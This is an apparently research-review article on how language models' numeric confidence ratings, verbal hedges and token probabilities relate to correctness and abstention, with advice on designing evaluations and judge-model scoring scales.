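Each model rated its chosen option in two separate calls. In one it gave an integer from 0 to 100, and in the other it picked one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each shown with its probability range. The last prompt asked the model to commit or abstain, urged caution, and warned that some questions had no correct option.

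The models withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the question set. They always withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. A signal can therefore predict the decision well and correctness badly. Kumaran measures the difference as:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-4o's 0–100 ratings distinguished answers it gave the user from answers it withheld with an AUROC of 0.84, but correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.61. The gap, calculated before rounding, is 0.24.

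| Confidence signal | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Word labels | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0–100 ratings | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token probabilities | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

Ratings lean towards the decision in both formats, so using words instead of digits doesn't remove the effect. The format does change the ratings of individual answers, though. The correlation between a model's word and digit ratings of the same answers was between 0.03 and 0.51, depending on the model and the question set.

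The labels are words, but they still form a rating scale. Kumaran did not test hedges in running text, so we don't know whether a sentence like "I think it is probably Lyon" shows the same tendency.

In five of the eight combinations of model and question set, token probabilities predicted the model's decision about as well as the better of the two rating formats, with a difference of 0.03 or less. The ratings were clearly better only for Qwen3 on both question sets and for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA. The ratings have large gaps mainly because they predict correctness poorly.

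The gap doesn't depend on the cautious wording of the last prompt. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the median gaps hardly changed. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models with only the word labels and found a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

### Readiness to commit or a consistent mistake?

Ratings can predict a model's decisions better than they predict correctness, even if a rating is only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70, its ratings predict those decisions perfectly, but they predict correctness less well because some answers rated 90 are wrong.

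To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from each rating the part that token probability could predict:

residual = actual rating − rating expected from the token probability

If a model typically gives a rating of 85 at a certain token probability but rates one such answer 95, the residual is +10. The residuals of the word labels still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The reverse calculation removes the part of the token probabilities that the labels can predict. Those residuals predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

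In several cases, the label residuals ranked right and wrong answers worse than chance. Kumaran treats this reversal as further evidence that the ratings contain something other than an estimate of correctness, but some of it may come from how the residuals are calculated. In the extreme case, Gemma 4 rated nearly every MMLU-Pro answer 100. Its expected rating rises with token probability, so subtracting it from a constant 100 leaves a residual that falls with token probability and ranks the answers in reverse. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for abstention, and the residuals' AUROCs were 0.215 and 0.177, almost exactly 1 minus those values.

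Labels that bunch near the top of the scale would show a milder version of this. The bunching would also lower the residuals' AUROC for abstention, so the 0.64 probably understates how much the labels add.

Kumaran concludes that the ratings contain a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer. But the same results could arise if the model consistently misjudged how likely its answers were to be right and acted on those misjudgements. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 0.7, but one contains a famous name. The model rates that answer too high, at 90, and the other too low, at 50, and commits only to the first. The residuals then predict its decisions perfectly but don't help predict which answer is right.

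Kumaran argues that if the residuals were only noise, they would predict neither outcome. That is true of noise that affects only the rating, but an error that affects both the rating and the decision would predict the decision. The residual analysis therefore shows that the rating and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but it doesn't show what that is.

What we can infer about the model's epistemic state from a rating depends on which explanation is right. If the shared part is a mistaken belief, a high rating for a wrong answer is still an accurate report of that belief. If it is a learned readiness to be helpful, we can infer little about the model's beliefs from the rating.

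Gemma 4's activations provide a little evidence. A probe just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. A probe at the end of the question scored only 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision to abstain therefore appears once the model has answered.

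We should expect some difference between 0.94 and 0.66, because the decision is the model's own output, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may never have learned. The steering experiment is more informative. Kumaran took the direction associated with high and low label ratings and removed the part it shared with token probability. Pushing Gemma 4's activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. So the decision depends on something specific to the ratings, though this too could be either a belief or a readiness to answer.

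### The same answer in another prompt

These comparisons treat the token probability of an answer as a fixed reference, but it depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters, using answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated number and its correctness label fixed, and read the answer's token probability after different prompts.

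| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The prompt that had produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated numbers had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated numbers are better than token probabilities, and one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better signal changed with the prompt by more than chance could explain. The count was also 8 for ECE.

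The original prompt asked for a short guess and a probability. Most of the change in AUROC came from asking for a short guess, and asking for the probability added only a little. This is likely because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a reply that starts with "Lyon" is improbable even if the model is sure of the city.

When the models chose from listed options on two of the question sets, the prompt changed the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. Kumaran's main experiments also used listed options, so the choice of prompt probably affects them less. It may well explain some of the conflicts between other studies, because some of the published comparisons that Kim and Kang reviewed measured the token probability with a prompt that asked for confidence and others with a prompt that did not.

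The model's stated confidence was also unstable when the researchers replaced its answer with another one. On TriviaQA, its confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher under the answer's standard name than under another accepted name. Across all four question sets, its confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer from another model.

When a model had answered wrongly, its confidence in its own wrong answer was about the same as in the correct answer, and 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't say where any of the answers came from. We would expect this pattern whether the rating measures the model's readiness to stand by an answer or reflects a mistaken belief.

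### What people's words and numbers measure

Psychologists found a similar mismatch between reports and behaviour in people. In three experiments, Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared verbal responses such as "very likely" with numeric ones such as "80% chance". The verbal responses were more sensitive to changes designed to affect how uncertain people felt, and they better predicted people's preferences and intentions. Windschitl and Wells suggest that asking people for a number makes them reason deliberately and apply rules, which they often don't do when making a decision.

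*The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* describes a later demonstration by the same two psychologists. If you hold 22 tickets in a raffle and other people hold 56, your chance of winning is 22 ÷ 78, or about 28%, however the other tickets are distributed. Yet people's non-numeric ratings of their chances, and their decisions, changed depending on whether one rival held many of those tickets or several people held a few each. Numeric probabilities tend not to respond to such changes.

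In this example, someone who gives 28% both times has the odds right. Their words are a better guide than the number to how they feel and what they will do, but a worse guide to the odds of winning the raffle. Windschitl draws a similarly limited conclusion in a later discussion of health risks, where he recommends non-numeric measures to researchers who want to predict behaviour.

This work supports the idea that a report of uncertainty can track behaviour more closely than it tracks the odds, and that the response format can change what a report measures. It doesn't support treating a language model's words as more revealing than its numbers. Kumaran's set of labels, the closest counterpart to the verbal scale, predicted the models' decisions better than the 0–100 ratings did in both Gemma models, but worse in Qwen3. The psychological explanation also assumes that people switch between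 intuitive and deliberate thinking, whereas Kumaran's non-reasoning models gave both kinds of rating without any written reasoning.

Research on communication, however, favors numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, alone or combined with words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. So a phrase can accurately reflect what a speaker feels but still convey the odds poorly to a listener.

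### One state, two states or a manner of speaking

The simplest account of all these results is that numbers and words are two noisy reports of one internal confidence. If so, the less noisy report should do better on every measure, and combining the two should help. Combining them helped in SELFDOUBT, at least for some models, but it would also help if the two contained different information.

Kumaran's published figures cover eight combinations of model and question set. In all eight, whichever format predicted correctness better, word labels or 0–100 ratings, also predicted abstention better. Some of the differences are tiny, but we would expect this pattern if the labels and ratings were reports of the same state and one of them was noisier.

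Token probabilities don't fit this pattern. For Qwen3 on SimpleQA, they predicted correctness better than the 0–100 ratings did (0.73 against 0.62), but predicted abstention much worse (0.67 against 0.88). If both were noisy readings of a single state, with unrelated noise, the same measure should predict both outcomes better.

That result favours an account with two states, one reflecting the evidence for the answer and the other the model's readiness to stand by it, or its possibly mistaken belief in it. But the division is between the token probabilities and the ratings the model writes, not between numbers and words. If hedges generally expressed the evidence and numeric ratings the readiness, hedges should predict correctness better than the ratings in every model, but in GPT-5 they did much worse.

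A third account is that both the numbers and the words are ways of speaking that the model learned in training. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a model's "learned communication style". People also use phrases like "unlikely" for more than reporting uncertainty. In *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel note that such phrases also suggest how the listener should view the outcome, and that speakers use them to save face.

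If confidence is a matter of style, whether numbers or hedges work better should depend on who trained the model, and a new instruction should change the signal even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The results for the ten models on SimpleQA fit both predictions. In all five OpenAI models, numbers ranked answers at least about as well as requested hedges, while both Claude models showed the reverse. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge raised the AUROC of its hedges from 0.62 to 0.82. Ten models are too few to establish a pattern by developer, and some of Claude's improvement may come from additional refusals.

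A model's hedging style can also convey information about its uncertainty. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on sentences whose hedges matched how much its answers varied under repeated sampling. They used only 200 questions, each with 40 example sentences. On a different question set, the AUROC of the model's unprompted hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The increase on new SimpleQA questions was smaller, from 0.48 to 0.58. The model apparently had usable information about its uncertainty that its ordinary hedges didn't express.

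A combination of these accounts fits best. The model has some information about how well supported its answer is, and after answering it forms an assessment that guides whether it stands by the answer. Training and prompting determine how much of either shows up in the number or the written reasoning. They can also weaken the connection between the number and the reasoning, as in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, where one model's better-calibrated numbers depended less on its reasoning. *Don't Ask* found that asking a model to rate its feelings may change the state the rating is supposed to describe.

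The Lyon answer hedges but gives a confidence of 95, and which signal is more reliable depends on the model that wrote it. If Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it in response to a request to hedge, the available results favour the hedges, and the reader should check the birthplace. If GPT-5 wrote it, the results favour the number, although an AUROC of 0.72 still leaves many wrong answers with high ratings. For a model without such results, the disagreement alone doesn't show which signal to believe.

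## How to design an evaluation that collects both

An evaluation can show whether to trust a particular model's numeric ratings or its written reasoning on one kind of task, which published results can't show for a model that nobody has tested. It requires a few hundred questions with known answers, and the model's rating and written reasoning for each. The prompts also need careful design, because several of the disagreements described so far came partly from the prompt.

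### What the number refers to

A confidence rating of 95 can refer to an answer the model has given or to one it has yet to give. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses a prompt for each. In one, the model rates its ability to answer correctly but doesn't answer, and in the other, it answers and then rates that answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model rates its chance of solving a mathematics problem before trying to solve it.

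A rating collected before the model answers helps with deciding whether to send the question to a stronger model without first paying for an answer. But it's poorly suited to comparison with the hedges in the answer. A model that rates its chances at 90 and then writes a hesitant solution may have run into the difficulty only while working on the problem. To compare the number with the words, the evaluation needs a rating of the finished answer.

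A model's rating can also depend on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same multiple-choice answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asks for a percentage each time. Running a small part of an evaluation both ways is an easy check for this effect. If the percentage is lower when the answer comes from the user, part of the higher rating reflected whose answer it was rather than how good it was.

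An answer that makes several claims needs a numeric rating for each, because a single rating of 80 can't be compared with both a firm sentence and a hedged one. Short answers rarely raise this problem. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) didn't split answers into separate claims when they built the training data for *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim.

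For opinions and self-reports, the evaluation should ask two questions, one for the rating and one for its reliability. The second should ask for something testable, such as whether the model's rating would stay within one point if the question were reworded. The evaluator can then reword the question and check the model's prediction, which isn't possible with a general remark that the rating may be unreliable.

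### One call or two

The simplest design asks for the rating and the reasoning in one prompt. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the model is asked to reason, answer, criticise its own reasoning and then state its confidence, so the number and the text concern the same answer. But the prompt also instructs the model that if its reasoning has a weak link, "your confidence must drop". This instruction may well produce better numbers, but it also means that agreement between the critique and the number partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The request for criticism also brings out doubts that an ordinary user would never see.

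If the evaluation uses two calls, the first can use the prompt that users actually send, which leaves the model's usual hedging intact. The second shows the model the question and its original answer and asks for a number, as in Kumaran's experiments. For reasoning models, one condition in those experiments also included the trace, so the rating could reflect it. The second call has to show the original answer rather than ask the question again, because otherwise the number and the hedges may describe different answers. In a longer conversation, the evaluator should delete the rating before continuing, since asking a model about its state can change that state.

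Collecting the rating and the written reasoning in two calls is the better default for an evaluation that compares them. A single call makes sense in a product that only needs one usable number.

The exact wording of the confidence question matters less, but it still affects the ratings. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two phrasings on 100 queries with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, which the paper considers reasonably stable. But about a quarter of the variation was unshared, and the correlation would be the same even if one phrasing raised every rating by ten points. Anyone comparing two models should therefore use the same wording for both.

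### Number first or text first

If a model gives its rating before it writes its reasoning, the rating can't reflect that reasoning. When a judge model writes its critique after its verdict, the critique also tends to fit the verdict better without being any more accurate.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that judges were usually less accurate when they wrote an explanation before scoring. The researchers had GPT-4o and three smaller models score responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first, and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In 30 of 40 comparisons, the judges identified the preferred response more often without the explanation. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each response separately on one benchmark, its accuracy was 79.3% without the explanation and 72.7% with it.

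Writing the explanation before the score seems to remove useful uncertainty. In GPT-4o, the typical spread of possible scores shrank from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Once a judge has written that a response is incomplete, it puts most of the probability on one score and little on the scores that a different explanation would have supported.

Explaining first usually did help when the judge had to choose between two responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' choices generally became less consistent when they were stopped from explaining them. Among answers of similar quality, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while a few stronger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

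A judge choosing between two responses should reason before it answers. For a score, an evaluator can request the number alone and get the critique in a separate call. A mismatch is then more informative because the two judgements were produced separately, but the critique no longer explains the score. A school that has to justify a grade to a student needs the explanation first and must accept the narrower range of scores that results.

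In either case, the criteria should stay the same for every answer to a question. Feng and colleagues had judges write a rubric once per question and apply it to every pair of answers. The share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places fell by 16.1%.

### How many points on the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six judge models rate 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if raters give the same scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater always scores a point higher than another.

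| Scale | Among people | Among judge models | Between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small. It came first on four of the six benchmarks, each represented by only 25 items. The 0–10 scale may have done worse partly because of the human raters. Agreement among the six men was 0.904 on the 0–5 scale and 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. Raters could use fractions, so a scale that allows only whole numbers from 0 to 5 is coarser than the one in the study.

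The same study found that scores on different scales aren't always interchangeable. When a judge scored the same items on all three scales, its scores agreed almost perfectly for moral dilemmas (0.96 on average) but less well for open-ended answers (0.74). A score of 4 out of 5 on an essay therefore can't safely be converted to 80 out of 100.

Dai and Wang compared five scales for rating a model's confidence in its own answers and found that 0–20 was the best and 0–5 the worst. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task itself. A value of 1 means the ratings use all the available information. The 0–20 scale beat 0–100 in all seven models, by 0.03 to 0.08, possibly because each of its steps equals five percentage points, so a preference for multiples of five percent doesn't make the ratings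 coarser.

The poor result for the 0–5 scale depends somewhat on how Dai and Wang separated high ratings from low ones. They used cutoffs at 90% and 95% of the scale, so a 4 out of 5 always counted as low. They also advise checking how often each rating occurs before calculating ECE, because if two or three values dominate, most confidence groups are nearly empty.

These results suggest using a 0–20 scale for confidence and a 0–5 scale with fractions for grades that people will also give, and piloting the scales on the actual task. An alternative is to use labels with stated ranges, such as the ten in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which define each label in advance for both the model and the analyst. The drawback is that the top label covers both an answer with a 91% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance.

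### One rating or many

A single rating is partly random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate each response ten times. The most stable judges gave their most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. Ties were also common. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so the two responses tied in 42.5%.

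An evaluation should record whether it repeated the rating, which shows how noisy the rating is, or the question, which shows how consistent the answers are. Repeating the question costs more because it also requires comparing the answers. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 per 1,000 questions for GPT-5 to check 20 additional answers to each and score the hedges.

Someone with access to the token probabilities can get much of the benefit of repeated ratings from one call. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) uses them to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. If a judge gives two responses a 4 out of 5 each but prefers one when comparing them directly, their probability-weighted average scores may differ, like those of the two answers rated 95 in the earlier example. *TrustJudge* asks for the score on a 100-point scale, takes this average and converts it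 to a five-point scale. The share of pairs whose scores conflicted with the direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and from 28.0% to 22.6% with GPT-4o.

Some of this improvement comes from breaking ties, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one response. Accuracy improved less. On the five-point scale, the new scores were closer than the old ones to the human-verified score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, where 50% would mean no difference.

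For direct comparisons, *TrustJudge* shows the model the responses in both orders and adds up the probabilities of each verdict. With this method, Llama 3.1 70B's rate of circular or otherwise incompatible preferences in sets of five responses fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. The method doesn't test whether a score fits the written critique, so it can supplement a comparison of scores and critiques but can't replace one.

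Girrbach and colleagues tested three "latent" ratings, which use information inside the model instead of the digit it writes. One is the probability-weighted average. Another is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good, and the third is a probe trained on activations at the point where the model would write its rating. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method scored the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks:

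| Judge | Written 1–10 rating | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The latent ratings mainly helped with choosing between responses. When the task was to match people's or GPT-4's scores for single responses, the weighted average did about as well as the written rating for the first three judges, and the probability of "yes" did worse.

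Qwen3's weighted average failed badly on both tasks, which the researchers attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, so the best rating starts with the same token as the worst. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids that risk. Either way, an evaluator should test a latent rating against labelled examples before relying on it.

### A procedure for mismatches

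Evaluators should fix the conversion from hedges to numbers before they see any results. Otherwise they can create or remove a conflict by changing the number assigned to "probably". Eikema and colleagues use nine bands based on human readings, in which "possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to handle refusals, requests for clarification and caveats about something other than the answer. They need to define a conflict too, for example as a number of at least 80 beside a hedge that converts to 0.6 or less.

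The next step is to validate the conversion on texts that weren't used to choose it. When Eikema and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand, GPT-5's readings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs. This shows that GPT-5 ordered the hedges much as they did, but its probabilities could still be consistently too high or too low, so the evaluation should also report the average error. The hand labels also followed the published correspondences between phrases and probabilities, so the agreement shows that GPT-5 applied these correctly, not that other readers would interpret the phrases the same way.

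The evaluator can then sort the items into four groups, by whether the number is high or low and whether the text is hedged. For a judge model, the second split is whether the written critique supports the score. People should read a sample from each group, seeing the text before the number, and note the reason for any conflict. The hedge may have a different meaning in context, the caveat may concern something else, or the model may really have contradicted itself. If most conflicts are misread hedges, the evaluator should fix the conversion and test it on new items.

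Difficult material needs more than one reader. Feng and colleagues gave the same pair of answers to different people in opposite orders, and the verdicts were incompatible for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

The report should give the conflict rate beside the score, list the two directions separately, and include the rate expected by chance. If a model writes 95 every time and hedges a third of its answers, its conflict rate is 33%, but that figure provides no information about individual answers.

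### An audit of 1,000 answers

Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 answers this way and, because the example is invented, knows how many are wrong:

| Number | Text | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No hedge | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| High | Hedged | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Low | No hedge | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Low | Hedged | 150 | 90 | 60% |

Accuracy is 75%. The number and the text conflict in 250 answers, or 25%. If the two were independent, 80% high numbers and 35% hedged answers would produce a conflict rate of 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65, or 41%. The actual rate is lower, so the two signals are related but far from identical.

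A team that reviews only the low numbers checks 200 answers and finds 110 of the 250 errors. If it can afford another 200 checks, it could add the answers with high numbers and hedges, or draw 200 at random from all those with high numbers:

| Answers reviewed | Checks | Errors found | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low numbers only | 200 | 110 | 17.5% |
| Plus 200 random high numbers | 400 | about 145 | about 17.5% |
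| Plus all hedged high numbers | 400 | 190 | 10% |

Using the hedges finds about 45 more errors for the same amount of work. This advantage depends entirely on the 40% error rate in the second group. If hedges were unrelated to errors among items with high ratings, 17.5% of that group would be wrong, like the rest, and reviewing it would find the same 35 errors as the random draw.

A real team doesn't know these rates in advance, but it can estimate them by checking a sample from each group, including the groups where the number and the text agree. If it checked 50 answers from each, it would expect to find 5, 20, 20 and 30 errors, and weighting by group size would give the total of 250. Even after the better review, 60 errors remain among the confident, unhedged answers, and neither signal can help find them.

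### When to keep one value and when to keep none

On the audit's figures, the hedges would be the better signal to keep if an evaluation could keep only one. With each signal split into two levels, the AUROC is 0.66 for the numeric ratings and 0.72 for the hedges. Combining the signals, with both kinds of conflict treated as a middle level of confidence, raises the AUROC to 0.76. SELFDOUBT also gained from combining the two in some models.

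A numeric rating is worth keeping when the result must be compared with a threshold or averaged, and the rating ranks answers at least as well as the written reasoning does on labelled questions of the same kind. The ratings should vary enough to be useful, and the report should show how often each value occurred.

The written reasoning is worth keeping when the ratings are nearly constant or when it contains a claim a person can check. If the model writes that a medical answer recommends an unsafe dose, the reader needs to see that even if the model scored the answer 9 out of 10. The model may be wrong, but a pharmacist can quickly check the dose, and the score alone wouldn't show what to check.

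No single value is defensible if nobody has tested either the ratings or the written reasoning on the task, if people who read the conflicting responses can't agree on how to interpret them, or if an opinion changes with the format of the question. Averaging a rating of 2 with text that reads like a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither. It's better to report both, with the prompts that produced them, and leave the item out of any ranking.

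### Training the two to agree

Developers can also reduce conflicts by training the model. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches a model to hedge according to how consistently it answers, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Eikema and colleagues drew ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They used their table to convert this rate into a hedge, had another model work the hedge into the answer, and fine-tuned the original model on the hedged answers.

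The results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, compare the tuned version with the original. The faithfulness score is the cMFG described earlier:

| | PopQA: faithfulness | PopQA: accuracy | Natural Questions: faithfulness | Natural Questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain prompt | 0.52 | 23.6% | 0.53 | 44.7% |
| Original, told to hedge | 0.58 | 24.9% | 0.60 | 48.0% |
| After tuning | 0.78 | 21.9% | 0.76 | 41.4% |

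The gain carried over to questions from outside the training set, though accuracy fell by up to about three points. The tuned model used the whole range of hedges, from "impossible" in 34% of its PopQA answers to "certain" in 2%, so uniform hedging, which can also raise cMFG, doesn't explain the gain.

Those hedges could still mislead a reader. When the tuned model had little confidence in an answer, it wrote sentences such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Most people would read this as a denial rather than a very unsure guess. The researchers acknowledge that the method also doesn't correct consistent mistakes, because a model that always gives the same false answer learns to describe it as certain.

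A numerical version trained on the same consistency estimates scored 0.81 on PopQA. If a model learned both its hedges and its numbers from those estimates, the two would usually agree, but their agreement would add little evidence about whether an answer is right, because both would come from the same source.

If training made the hedges in the audit simply follow the numbers, the conflict rate would fall from 25% to zero and accuracy would stay at 75%. But the confident, unhedged group would now contain all 800 answers with high numbers, and its error rate would rise from 10% to 17.5%, because 80 wrong answers would have lost their hedges.

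Training a model towards a better target than the old numbers could still help users, because both the numbers and the text might improve. Checking whether they did requires evidence that the training didn't use, such as new labelled questions or the model's decisions to stand by its answers. The same caution applies to prompts that tell a model to make its confidence match its critique, and to calibration training, which made the number depend less on the reasoning in one vision-language model. To see what changed, an evaluator should collect the numbers and the text before and after training, and compare the error rates in all four groups.
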